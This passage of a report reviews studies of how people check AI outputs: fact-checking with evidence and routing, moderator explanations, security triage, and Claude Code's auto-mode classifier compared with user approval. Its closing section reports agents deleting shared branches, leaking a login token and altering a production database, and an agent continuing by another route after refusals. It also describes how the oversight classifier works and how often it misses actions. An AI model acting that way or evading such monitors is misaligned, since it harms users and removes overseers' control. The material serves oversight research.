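| 0.62 or lower | 280 | 169 | 200 |
| All | 1,918 | 1,682 (87.7%) | 1,713 (89.3%) |

The combination got about 30 more sentences right. Each of the 280 sentences needed about 5.5 ratings, and workers in a later round completed about 14 ratings an hour. At that pace, all the ratings would take about 108 hours, or roughly three and a half hours for each extra correct answer. That may be worthwhile for a claim about a drug dose, but far too long for a low-stakes claim, such as one about strawberries.

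Routing by confidence also misses many errors. The AI made about 236 mistakes, and about 125 of them were in the confident group, where no worker's answer could correct them. Similarly, the phone company's reviewers could not correct harmful replies that the filter passed. The gain may also be somewhat smaller on new sentences, because the researchers chose the 0.62 threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the result.

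### Ten groups, nine kinds of help

The researchers next tested whether the AI could help people with the doubtful sentences. They divided workers into ten groups, with an average of 72 people in each. One group had no help. The others saw different parts of the AI's output:

- **Search results:** the AI's searches and short extracts from the pages it found.
- **Evidence:** the quotations the AI selected, always shown together with the search results.
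- **Reasoning:** the separate claims and an explanation of how the evidence bears on each.
- **Verdict:** accurate or inaccurate.
- **Confidence:** a label and a percentage, such as "low (65%)".

A debate group saw two full outputs side by side, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. Every group that received AI help also saw warnings that the AI could be wrong.

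| What workers saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% correct | 61.5% correct |
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
| Evidence | Better (79.3%) | No clear change (64.0%) |
| Evidence and reasoning | Better | No clear change |
| Evidence, reasoning and confidence | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
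| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | Better (86%) | Worse |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | Better (84%) | Worse |
| Debate | No clear change | No clear change |

These figures are for individual workers on the 280 doubtful sentences, so the 71.3% in the first row matches the earlier majority-vote figure only by coincidence.

Evidence was the only kind of help that produced a statistically significant increase in overall accuracy, from 67.3% to 73.3% (p = 0.023). This is modest support because the researchers tested nine kinds of help. If none had any effect and the comparisons were independent, at least one would still produce a result this strong about one time in five. Evidence also did significantly better than debate or a verdict with confidence, but its lead over the other six kinds could be due to chance.

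Workers shown a debate had the lowest overall accuracy, at 64.9%, although the difference from no help could be due to chance. The debate neither misled nor helped them. The debate screen had about twice as much text as the next longest display, and the workers may have ignored it. The researchers had not trained the AI to argue both sides, so a better debater might help more.

### Why a verdict can undo the benefit of evidence

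Workers who saw evidence, reasoning and a verdict were right 69.8% of the time overall, slightly more often than those with no help. They were right 86% of the time when the AI was right. Together, these figures imply that they were right only about 45% of the time when the AI was wrong, which is worse than tossing a coin. They saw the same kind of quotations as the evidence group, so the reasoning and verdict seem to have cancelled out much of the quotations' benefit.

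A more accurate AI would make the verdict look better on average. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, and suppose that workers respond to right and wrong answers as they did in the experiment. Their accuracy would then be:

with evidence: 79.3*a* + 64.0(1 − *a*)

with evidence, reasoning and verdict: 86*a* + 45(1 − *a*)

The second display gives better results than the evidence once *a* passes about 74%, but above about 76% the AI alone is more accurate than a single worker with either display. A company would therefore have very little reason to show workers the reasoned verdict, which is the best option only between those two thresholds. Using majority votes instead of single workers would change the exact figures.

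Vasconcelos and colleagues' argument that people weigh the effort of checking against the possible gain helps to explain these results. In a simplified form, let *q* be how likely the person thinks it is that the AI is wrong, *B* the benefit of catching a mistake and *c* the effort of checking. The person checks when:

*q* × *B* > *c*

An explanation can reduce *c*, which encourages checking. It can also reduce *q* by making the answer look more trustworthy, which discourages checking.

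In Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze experiments, the AI chose one of four exits and was right 80% of the time. In one condition, it explained its choice with a highlighted line from the start to the exit. When the AI was wrong, the line passed through a wall, so anyone who followed it could see the mistake. On the largest mazes, the line reduced over-reliance compared with showing only the AI's choice. A written list of directions, such as "left, up, right", did not, because following it through a large maze takes a lot of effort. When the line also turned blue after crossing a wall, over-reliance fell to zero, although only 15 people saw that version.

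A quotation that directly supports or contradicts a claim probably takes less effort to check than a paragraph of reasoning, which the reader still has to compare with the sources. This is a plausible explanation of DeepMind's results, but the experiment did not measure workers' effort or how likely they thought the AI was to be wrong.

The two studies got different results when they offered people more money for correct answers. Vasconcelos and colleagues reduced over-reliance by paying 50 cents for each correct maze instead of one cent. DeepMind offered to double workers' hourly pay if at least 80% of their ratings were correct. This raised unaided accuracy on the sentences the AI got wrong from 61.4% to 67.1%, but workers who saw the reasoned verdict still did much worse on those sentences than unaided workers. The payment rules may partly explain the difference, because every correct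 maze earned money, while a DeepMind worker who expected to score 70% would gain nothing from one more correct rating.

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had found a similar danger in written explanations. They asked 80 online workers to check claims that other people had written to be misleading. Some saw passages from Wikipedia, and others saw an explanation from ChatGPT, which gave the right answer 78% of the time. Overall, workers were right 73% of the time with passages, 74% with explanations and 59% without help. When ChatGPT was wrong, however, those who read its explanation were right only 35% of the time, compared with 54% with passages and 49% without help.

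Workers took about one minute per claim with the explanations, compared with two and a half with the passages. This helps a team with a long queue, but workers spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, so they did not seem to notice when they needed to slow down. Showing arguments for both sides reduced over-reliance, as in DeepMind's debate, but workers were no more accurate than with the passages.

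### Combining evidence with routing

DeepMind's researchers then combined their two methods. The AI rated the sentences it was confident about, and 264 workers who were shown evidence rated the other 280. A single worker was right 75.1% of the time on those 280 sentences. The majority vote was right 84.5% of the time, or on about 237 sentences, compared with 200 for unaided workers and 169 for the AI. Accuracy on the full set rose to 91.3%, from 89.3% with unaided workers and 87.7% with the AI alone.

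The evidence may not account for all of the two-point gain. The unaided ratings came from the first round of the study, while the rounds with evidence came later and were open to people who had already taken part. The researchers acknowledge that these workers' extra practice may have raised their accuracy.

A third round shows how much practice can matter. A single unaided worker now judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly, up from 75.1% in the first round. On the 280 doubtful sentences, unaided accuracy rose from 67.3% in the second round to 74.1% in the third. Showing workers evidence no longer made a clear difference to their accuracy. Those who saw everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, were right only 70.0% of the time, significantly less often than those with no help.

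| Who answered the 280 doubtful sentences in the third round | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| Majority vote, no help | 90.3% |
| Majority vote, evidence | 90.5% |
| Majority vote, full display | 88.9% |

Practised workers without help therefore came within one percentage point of the earlier 91.3%. Practice could account for about half of the gain credited to evidence. A company that tests a display on new staff should test it again a few months later, because the help may have become useless or harmful by then.

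### Getting people to read the evidence

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, a 2025 study of people answering questions with an AI's help, found that adding sources reduced over-reliance on wrong answers. However, *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants clicked on a source only 22% to 28% of the time. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from seeing the name of a respectable source rather than from reading the source.

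Warren and colleagues put the evidence on the same screen as the AI's answer and hid the names of the sources. In their experiment, 208 online workers each judged eight claims, and 64% opened both pieces of evidence every time. Written explanations made people less likely to do so. Of the workers without an explanation, 83% opened both every time, compared with 55% to 57% of those with one.

However, the explanations did not significantly increase over-reliance. Workers accepted the AI's wrong verdicts 36% of the time without an explanation, and 32% or 39% with one, depending on its type. But even the workers without an explanation saw the AI's verdict and confidence, which were enough to mislead people in DeepMind's study. Warren and colleagues' experiment therefore shows that explanations may add little further harm when evidence is easy to open, but not whether people would do better without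 the verdict.

Help with finding evidence may be more valuable when the documents are long. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for checking default judgments, which courts can issue when a defendant does not respond. In 204 paired comparisons, reviewers who had the assistant's citations were 5.3 percentage points more accurate than reviewers without help and worked 24% to 34% faster, whereas every kind of help in DeepMind's study made workers slower. Legal reviewers have to find particular facts in a case file, so a citation can save them a search.

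### Routing is harder on other tasks

DeepMind's method depends on the AI being less confident when it is wrong, which isn't always true. The study's lead researcher has since led two projects that tested similar methods on a wider range of tasks.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used questions about general knowledge, long documents and deception. Sending questions to people when GPT-5-mini's confidence was low raised accuracy only slightly, from 68.9% for the model alone to 69.3%. The model was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, so its confidence was a poor guide to which questions needed a person. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, which also limited the possible gain.

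Xu and colleagues also showed people the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, on questions where the AI had low confidence. Human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. Most of the improvement came from people accepting correct suggestions. When the AI was wrong, accuracy rose by only 5.3 points, which could have been due to chance.

The second project is closer to the work of a safety reviewer. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, including biased answers, deceptive conversations and plans for AI agents. Majority votes of three unaided people were right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right 65.3% of the time. They made different mistakes, so choosing the better of the two answers on each item would have raised accuracy to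 78.0%. The researchers tried several methods for making that choice, known as routing, but these captured almost none of the gain. Even when the researchers picked the best method for each test after seeing the results, accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better of the two sources alone.

Two kinds of AI help made people less likely to correct the AI. One showed people up to three possible answers with reasons, and their accuracy on items Sonnet had got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. The other split each task into smaller questions and filled in most of the answers, which reduced human accuracy on items Google's Gemini had got wrong from 36.2% to 21.8%.

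People reviewing agent plans missed 10.3% of the detailed unsafe ones without help, and 18.8% or 15.1% with AI help, depending on the method. They also raised fewer false alarms about safe plans when they had help, so an average accuracy score could hide the rise in missed unsafe plans. That rise would matter a great deal to a company using people as a final check.

Shi and colleagues treat these comparisons as observational, so the results do not prove that the help caused the decline. The assistants also lacked web search on some factual tasks where the AI used for comparison had it. Neither kind of help consisted of evidence alone, so the project does not contradict DeepMind's finding that evidence can help people without misleading them. It is still a good reason to test that finding on safety decisions before relying on it.

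### What a final answer can't show

DeepMind's researchers counted the AI as wrong whenever its final verdict was wrong, even if it had found the right quotation and then misunderstood it. A worker could have used that quotation to reach the right answer while rejecting the AI's verdict. The "wrong" cases therefore include some in which the AI gave useful help, which may be why its evidence did not harm workers' judgement in those cases.

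The study also compared separate groups, so it can't show how many individuals changed their minds. On sentences that the AI got wrong, unaided workers were wrong 38.5% of the time, while workers who saw evidence, reasoning and a verdict were wrong about 55% of the time. That net increase of about 16 points could come from misleading 16 people in every hundred, or from misleading 25 and helping nine.

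Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, used a design that can separate these cases. They asked 274 people to identify birds in photographs, showed them an AI's suggestion and let them change their answer. Two measures then describe how well people used the advice:

- **Accepting good advice:** the share of cases in which a person who was wrong at first switched to the AI's right answer.
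- **Resisting bad advice:** the share of cases in which a person who was right at first kept that answer when the AI was wrong.

People who saw only the AI's suggestion accepted good advice 41.1% of the time and resisted bad advice 88.8% of the time. Those who also saw similar photographs with the important features highlighted accepted good advice 50.4% of the time and resisted bad advice 72.7% of the time. Casolin and colleagues found no reliable benefit from any style of explanation, but explanations that included example photographs made people more likely to follow wrong advice. A study that recorded only final answers would also have counted people as over-reliant if they had already made the same mistake before seeing the AI's suggestion.

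DeepMind's workers were recruited online and paid by the hour, so their results may not apply to practitioners. Experiments with working moderators and people with security knowledge are a useful comparison. Evidence is also easier to find for fact-checking than for many safety decisions. The phone company's closest equivalent would be to hide the 0.8 risk score and show the support agent the customer's remarks about not sleeping, the divorce and not "needing it any more". The agent could read them in seconds, but couldn't check on the web what the customer meant. If the software left out the forwarding address in Lisbon, the quotations could be as misleading as a wrong score.

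## Explanations tested on moderators and people with security knowledge

Professional moderators decide all day whether posts break a written policy, so they should need less help than the online workers in Google DeepMind's experiments. In *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) tested whether explanations could still make moderators faster. The researchers, from the University of Edinburgh and Snapchat's parent company, Snap, recruited 25 Snapchat moderators, none of them new hires.

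### A general rule or tagged words

Each moderator judged 2,400 English posts, 800 in each of three settings. In the first setting, moderators saw only the post and a note that someone had reported it as potentially harmful. The second added the general policy rule that the post supposedly broke. The third highlighted words in the post and labeled their role.

For the post "immigrants are parasites", the general rule would be a long sentence about dehumanising comparisons between insects and people with a protected characteristic, such as race or religion, and every post of that kind would get the same sentence. The tags would instead mark "immigrants" as the target and "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison.

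The posts and their tags came from PLEAD, a public research collection tagged by human annotators. Calabrese and colleagues used human tags because the best published model for producing them scored only 53 out of 100 on F1, and they reasoned that explanations that were wrong half the time would hide the value of correct ones.

The researchers planted errors in some explanations to keep the task realistic. In each setting, 640 of the 800 posts broke the policy and had a correct explanation. Another 80 broke it but had a wrong explanation, and the last 80 broke no rule but had an explanation that treated them as violations. One harmless post, for example, quoted an insult about women and told the speaker to shut up. The correct tags marked "Shut up" as disagreement with the insult, and the altered version left that tag out. The researchers edited the wrong tags by hand to make them plausible,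 because moderators might have learned to ignore all the tags if the errors were obvious.

The experiment therefore shows what tags could do if an AI system found violations with 90% accuracy and explained 80% of the posts correctly. Calabrese and colleagues said the models available in 2024 could not do this. Current models are much better, but a company would still have to measure how often its own model tags the right words.

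### How much time the tags saved

Moderators spent an average of 18.14 seconds on a post. Tags reduced this by 1.34 seconds, or 7.4% (p < 0.001), while the general rule changed it by only 0.02 seconds. In eight hours of uninterrupted work, a moderator with tags would judge about 1,710 posts instead of 1,590.

Moderators' times varied widely around the average. Without explanations, the fastest moderator took 6.58 seconds per post and the slowest took 45.03 seconds. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

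| Explanation | Moderators who got faster | No clear change | Moderators who got slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tags | 9 | 13 | 3 |
| General rule | 5 | 13 | 7 |

Of the nine moderators who started with tags, two got faster with them and three got slower. Of the 16 who saw tags later, seven got faster and none got slower. Almost half of the moderators said the posts differed from their usual work, so they probably needed time to adjust whichever setting came first. The researchers varied the order of the settings to limit this effect. Tags came first slightly more often than the other settings, so the adjustment period is unlikely to explain the time they saved.

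The published margin of error puts the average saving between about 0.7 and 2 seconds. That range is probably too narrow for predicting the effect on another team, because the statistical model allowed for differences in moderators' usual speeds but assumed that tags changed everyone's speed by the same amount. The table suggests that the effect varied between moderators.

A 7.4% cut in reading time would save the phone company's reviewers six of their 81 hours a day. If tags instead saved a fixed 1.34 seconds per reply, the reviewers would save less than an hour a day. Buying a filter with fewer false alarms would help the company more than buying a better explanation.

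### Accuracy and preference

Neither kind of explanation significantly changed accuracy. The overall scores are a weak test of the explanations, because only one post in ten was harmless. A moderator who marked every post as a violation would have scored 90%, close to the best score anyone achieved without explanations (92.13%).

The 80 harmless posts are a better test of over-reliance, since a moderator who followed the tags would have removed them. Accuracy on these posts did not change significantly either, which is a good sign that the tags did not cause much over-reliance. But the 25 moderators made only 2,000 judgements of these posts in each setting, so a drop of one or two percentage points could have gone unnoticed. The 80 violations with wrong tags are a weaker test, because a moderator who believed a wrong tag would still have reached the right verdict.

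Some of the moderators' "errors" may also have been better judgements than the labels in the answer key. Those labels came from the annotators of the public collection, with some changes to fit Snapchat's policy, whereas platforms normally treat their moderators' decisions as correct.

In a survey afterwards, 21 of the 25 moderators preferred the tags, two preferred the general rule and two had no preference. Fifteen said they had used the tags consistently, but only two said this of the general rule. Most looked at the rule only when in doubt, presumably because they already knew the policy. Despite the tags' popularity, only nine moderators became measurably faster with them.

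Moderators criticised the tags that were wrong and said they sometimes still had to read the whole post for context. In their ordinary work, they were most often unsure because of slang, unfamiliar words or symbols, and missing cultural background. Highlighting a slang word does not tell a moderator what it means. Calabrese and colleagues suggest adding a written explanation for difficult posts, which might improve accuracy but would probably not save time.

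### Deciding which web domains to block

Security staff make a similar decision when they block a web domain, such as example.com. A block can keep employees off a site that steals passwords, but a mistaken block can cut them off from a site they need. In *You Know Why, but Still Rely*, Roch, Sievers and colleagues (2026) used this task to study how explanations of an AI's decisions affected 139 people with cybersecurity knowledge.

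Participants reported lower trust after using the AI with explanations. The explanations neither improved performance nor made the task feel more demanding. Participants' comments suggested that they were applying their own criteria. Roch and colleagues think that showing participants the AI's boundary between malicious and harmless domains may have made the decision seem more ambiguous.

Security managers had given the researchers reason to expect a different result. *Navigating Autonomy* (Roch, Sievers and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 27 security experts, most of them in senior positions. Their trust in an AI tool depended heavily on its transparency. They weighed that trust against the type of task, the benefits and the risks when deciding how independently the tool should act. But transparency can also lower trust, because seeing how a tool works can give an expert a reason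 to doubt it.

The lack of improvement does not rule out a small benefit. Even if the 139 participants had formed just two equal groups, the experiment would have missed an improvement of 0.3 standard deviations more often than not. (A standard deviation is a measure of how much people's scores typically differ from the average.)

### Why lower trust can be an improvement

Trust is a belief that a tool will perform as expected, together with a willingness to depend on it. Correct reliance is the behaviour of accepting the tool's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. A questionnaire can measure trust, but it can't show whether people reject the advice that is wrong.

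Suppose an AI advises three analysts on whether to block or allow 100 domains, and is right about 80 of them.

| Analyst | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows all the advice | 0 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 80 |
| Rejects 20 pieces at random | 16 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 68 |
| Rejects 20 pieces after checking | 5 of 80 | 15 of 20 | 90 |

The second and third analysts follow the AI equally often and might report the same level of trust, but one makes 22 more correct decisions than the other. With only two options, rejecting the AI's advice is correct exactly when the advice is wrong, so lower trust improves accuracy if more than half of the additional rejections are of wrong advice.

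That threshold changes when one kind of error is worse than the other. If allowing a malicious domain is ten times as bad as blocking a harmless one, an analyst should overrule advice to allow a domain once the chance that it is malicious passes about 9%. Many of those blocks will be wrong, so a sensible analyst could seem to distrust the advice and have a lower accuracy score.

An explanation can reduce trust for a good reason. For example, it might show that the AI recommended blocking a domain mainly because it was registered last week. Attackers often use new domains, but an analyst who knows it is the marketing department's new campaign site should reject the advice. That analyst might then be more careful about the AI's advice on other new domains, and so report lower trust.

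Trust could fall without changing performance in two ways. People may say they trust the AI less but follow it as before, or they may catch more of its mistakes but reject equally more of its good advice. The first group needs a reason to act on its doubts, and the second needs help telling good advice from bad. A company could find out which problem it has by measuring performance separately for cases where the AI was right and where it was wrong, as Casolin and colleagues did with people identifying birds.

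### Why tags worked better

Neither experiment found that explanations led to better decisions. Snapchat's moderators made decisions of about the same quality in less time. In a survey, the moderators also said which explanation they preferred, but preferring an explanation is different from trusting it, since a moderator could like the tags as a reading aid and still doubt the system behind them.

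The best evidence that format matters comes from within the Snapchat experiment. The same moderators used both kinds of explanation, with the same policy and the same rate of planted errors, and only the tags saved time. A tag directs attention to words that the moderator has to read anyway. An analyst who reads an explanation of how an AI separates malicious domains from harmless ones must also judge whether the AI's criterion is a good one, which can be harder than judging the domain.

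A security tool could also highlight a specific detail, such as the digit "1" where a domain uses it in place of the letter "l" to imitate a bank's name. An analyst would see the trick immediately. This would be a fairer comparison with Snapchat's tags, but it would work only when the evidence is visible in the name. A domain's registration date and past traffic come from other sources, which the analyst may also need to check.

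Shared rules probably also helped. Snapchat's moderators all worked from one policy, and the researchers reworded the general rules to match it. People who judge domains by their own criteria lack a shared standard, so an explanation can be accurate about the AI and still seem irrelevant or wrong to them. A security team could first agree on written criteria and require the AI to cite them. Disagreements with the AI would then be easier to interpret, although neither experiment tested whether decisions would improve.

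### One suggestion or arguments for several

When a decision involves many categories, a single explained suggestion can steer a person away from the right one. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to let users report illegal content and asks those users to give reasons. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of AI help in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* with 450 online participants in Germany, who were ordinary users rather than professional moderators.

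Each participant reviewed 12 posts, two of them illegal, on an imitation of Facebook's reporting system. For the illegal posts, they had to choose the provision of German law that applied. One group had no AI help. Another saw a single suggested provision with a short rationale, and a third saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none selected. The AI help given to these two groups was right about one illegal post and wrong about the other.

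| | One suggestion | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Median decision time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

The difference when the AI was right could be due to chance, but the 28-point difference when it was wrong could not. People rejected the AI's mistakes more often with the two-sided arguments, even though the wrong provision came with the strongest support. The most damaging mistakes were those in which the AI favoured a provision closely related to the correct one. People found it much easier to reject a provision unrelated to the post.

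If these percentages held generally, the single suggestion would produce more accurate reports only when the AI was right more than about 86% of the time. At that level, the AI alone would be more accurate than people using either kind of help. A platform can't simply remove the user, because the reporting system exists for users to make their own complaints. The platform could reasonably accept the single suggestion's risks if its AI were very accurate and users tended to abandon slow forms, but Sekwenz and colleagues did not test whether half a minute makes users abandon a form.

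Choosing the right law more often did not lead to better explanations. Two trained raters found no reliable difference in quality between reasons participants wrote with AI help and those they wrote without it. Seeing arguments did not make participants more restrained either. When the AI favoured an overly broad provision, 91.7% of those who saw arguments chose a severe action such as removal, compared with 81.5% of those who saw one suggestion, though this difference could be due to chance.

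### What checking costs in security operations

An explanation saves time only if checking it takes less time than doing the task unaided. Nath, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break*, studied this in security operations centres, where staff investigate alerts about possible cyberattacks. They analysed 892 Reddit posts from December 2022 to September 2025.

The posts most often described language models as advisory tools. An analyst might give a model some logs and a timeline, ask what connects them, and then decide what to do. Other teams had a model examine incoming alerts and propose a response, which a person approved or rejected. One team let its model handle frequent, low-impact alerts and sent only unusual alerts to people. Only five posts described systems that handled whole classes of routine work by themselves. One of these systems could disconnect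 a computer from the network or disable a suspicious account.

Opinions in the posts were mostly favourable about speed (54 to 10) but overwhelmingly unfavourable about reliability (55 to 3). One senior analyst reported that the average time to triage an alert, or sort it by urgency, had fallen from 45 minutes to under two minutes, but that team still did not let the model take action. Another poster's team spent nearly four times as much effort correcting its model as on actual incidents.

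Both stories can be true, because the saving depends on how long the checking takes. Suppose an alert takes 45 minutes to investigate without help. With a model, the analyst spends two minutes reading its analysis and *c* minutes checking it. If the analysis is wrong for one alert in five, and the analyst then has to start again, the average time is:

2 + *c* + 0.2 × 45 = 11 + *c* minutes

A ten-minute check brings the average down to 21 minutes, less than half the original time. If the check takes 35 minutes because the analyst has to go back through most of the logs, the average is 46 minutes and the model saves no time. Skipping the check would cut the time to two minutes, but the analyst would then accept a wrong conclusion on one alert in five.

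Some posters complained that models invented evidence to support their conclusions. An analyst who suspects this has to check the original logs, which increases *c*. Software could reduce that work by confirming that every quoted log entry exists, as DeepMind's system did for its quotations from web pages. The analyst would still need to judge whether the model had left out an important entry.

Posts about tools already in use suggest that people favour tasks they can check easily. Writing scripts and search queries accounted for 28% of these uses and reports for 26%, compared with 18% for triage and incident response. An analyst can check a script by running it on test data, but may not discover that they wrongly dismissed an alert until an attacker does damage.

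Reddit posts can't show how common any of these arrangements are. The posters described their own experiences, Nath and colleagues could not verify the posters' jobs, and Reddit users tend to be unusually interested in new technology. The latest posts are from September 2025, so many of the complaints concern models much weaker than those a security team could buy now.

Better models would make fewer mistakes, but someone would still need the experience to recognise those that remain. Many posters expected language models to take over entry-level work, which is how analysts have traditionally gained that experience. Nath and colleagues point out that a centre which automates its junior tasks may later struggle to find people who can check the automation.

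## Claude Code: user approval compared with an automatic check

Like a security analyst, a developer who works with a coding agent must decide whether to check or trust what the tool proposes, in this case commands, many times an hour. Anthropic's Claude Code originally left most of these decisions to the user through approval prompts. During 2026 Anthropic replaced most of the prompts with "auto mode", in which a classifier decides, and ran an experiment that compared people and the classifier on the same dangerous commands.

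### Why the agent asked

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes the original settings as deliberately conservative. Claude asked for approval before every file change and every shell command. A shell command is a typed instruction that can do anything from listing files to wiping a disk.

The caution had a basis in Anthropic's own incident log. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which the company published in March 2026, describes some of the incidents. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared code repository. Others uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster and tried to restructure a production database, which a live service depends on. In each case the agent was trying to help but did more than the user wanted, which Anthropic calls overeager behaviour.

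Asking for approval every time produces a lot of prompts, and Claude Code users accepted 93% of them. One of the 18 practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) said the prompts defeated the purpose of working faster "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

Many users avoided the prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. By June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had also written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and many of these rules allowed any program in a common language such as Python. A sandbox, an isolated area where programs can't reach the rest of the computer, is safer, but someone has to configure it for each new task.

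*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt gave too little information about what the command would do to the user's files. Some reports involved both. Better prompts would have helped only some of these users, since most had turned on automatic approval.

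### How auto mode decides

Auto mode takes each action through up to four steps:

1. Claude can read and search files without a check. It can also edit files inside the project folder, because the user can review those changes later. Narrow rules written by the user still apply, but auto mode ignores broad ones, such as a rule that permits any Python program.
2. Other actions, including most shell commands and web requests, go to a fast filter. It answers only yes or no, and its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
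3. If the filter blocks an action, the same model considers it again and reasons before answering. This slower check can release the action.
4. If the second check also blocks the action, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision returns to the user.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier commands. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't use them to persuade the classifier to approve something. Removing the results makes it harder for hostile text on a web page to influence the verdict. But the classifier sometimes lacks a fact it needs. If Claude proposes to cancel job "abc123", the classifier may not be able to tell whose job that is.

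More than 20 default rules describe what to block, such as destroying data or sending it outside the organisation. The classifier also has to judge whether the user authorised the action. For example, a user who writes "clean up old branches" may mean only the copies on their own computer, so the classifier should block an attempt to delete shared copies.

An agent may try something else after a block. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from OpenAI's agent, Codex, which then carried on by another route. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new route respected the refusals. Anthropic instructs Claude not to work around a block, and the return to the user is a backstop in case it keeps trying.

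According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code also blocks an action if the server's check returns no verdict. Microsoft's content filter, by contrast, lets text through when it fails.

Auto mode began as an optional preview in March 2026 and became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans in August. In recent versions, interactive terminal sessions on every plan start in auto mode, with a few exceptions.

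### What the second check gains and loses

In March, Anthropic published error rates for the fast filter alone and for both stages together.

| Test set | Error | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from Anthropic staff's sessions | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

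Of 10,000 harmless actions, the second check would cut the number blocked from 850 to 40, but it also more than doubled the miss rate on real overeager actions.

The 17% is about nine of 52 actions, a sample so small that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic also collected only actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards. The sample therefore leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, and the classifier might do better or worse on those.

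In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A request to tidy up a proposed code change, for instance, is not permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of each change outweighed the benefits.

False alarms matter less here than in a queue of flagged chatbot replies. If 10 of 10,000 actions were dangerous, the two stages would stop about eight of them, along with about 40 harmless actions, so only one block in six would be correct. A human reviewer would resent that ratio, but after a false alarm in auto mode, the agent usually only has to retry once.

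Anthropic conceded in March that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who checked every action carefully. The company did not yet have a figure for how many dangerous commands ordinary users caught.

### One dangerous command for each of 1,053 testers

For the study it published in August, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers did coding work in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the auto mode classifier.

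The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%) and the classifier stopped 937 (89.0%). Anthropic also reported that the classifier alone stopped 800 and the testers alone stopped six. The rest of the table can be calculated from these figures.

| | Classifier stopped it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
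| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the tester or the classifier could have vetoed a command, the two together would have stopped 943 harmful commands, or 89.6%. Adding a person to the classifier would have improved detection by about half a percentage point, and users would still have had to answer every prompt. Under the costs assumed earlier for the phone company, review stops being worthwhile once people miss about half of the harmful items, and these testers missed 86%.

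People also stopped a smaller share of the commands that the classifier missed (5.2%) than of those it caught (14.6%), a gap that chance would rarely produce. Google DeepMind argues for combining human and automatic checks on the grounds that they tend to fail on different cases. In this study they mostly failed on the same ones, perhaps because a classifier often passes the same commands that look routine to a person.

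Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The drop is consistent with approval fatigue, but Anthropic does not say whether it randomized when the dangerous commands appeared. If the testers who reached 50 prompts were the ones who clicked fastest, differences between testers would explain some of the drop.

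Fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because even the early testers approved five in six dangerous commands. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that human attention is limited, so a guard that sends people more actions to review can make an agent less safe. The fall from 17% to 5% fits that argument. But a company that only cut the number of prompts might get back to just 17%.

Practitioners describe themselves as more careful than this. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 47.7% of the 107 people who answered questions about permissions said they read requests carefully, while 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Anthropic's testers were different people doing someone else's work, so the two results don't strictly conflict, but survey answers about careful reading are weak evidence of what people catch. Salerno and colleagues also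 warn against tools that learn from past approvals, because a user who has clicked "allow" 50 times may have done so out of fatigue rather than preference.

### Plans and single actions

Claude Code can also show the user a plan before it edits any code. Users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of individual permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people approve prompts by reflex but think carefully about plans.

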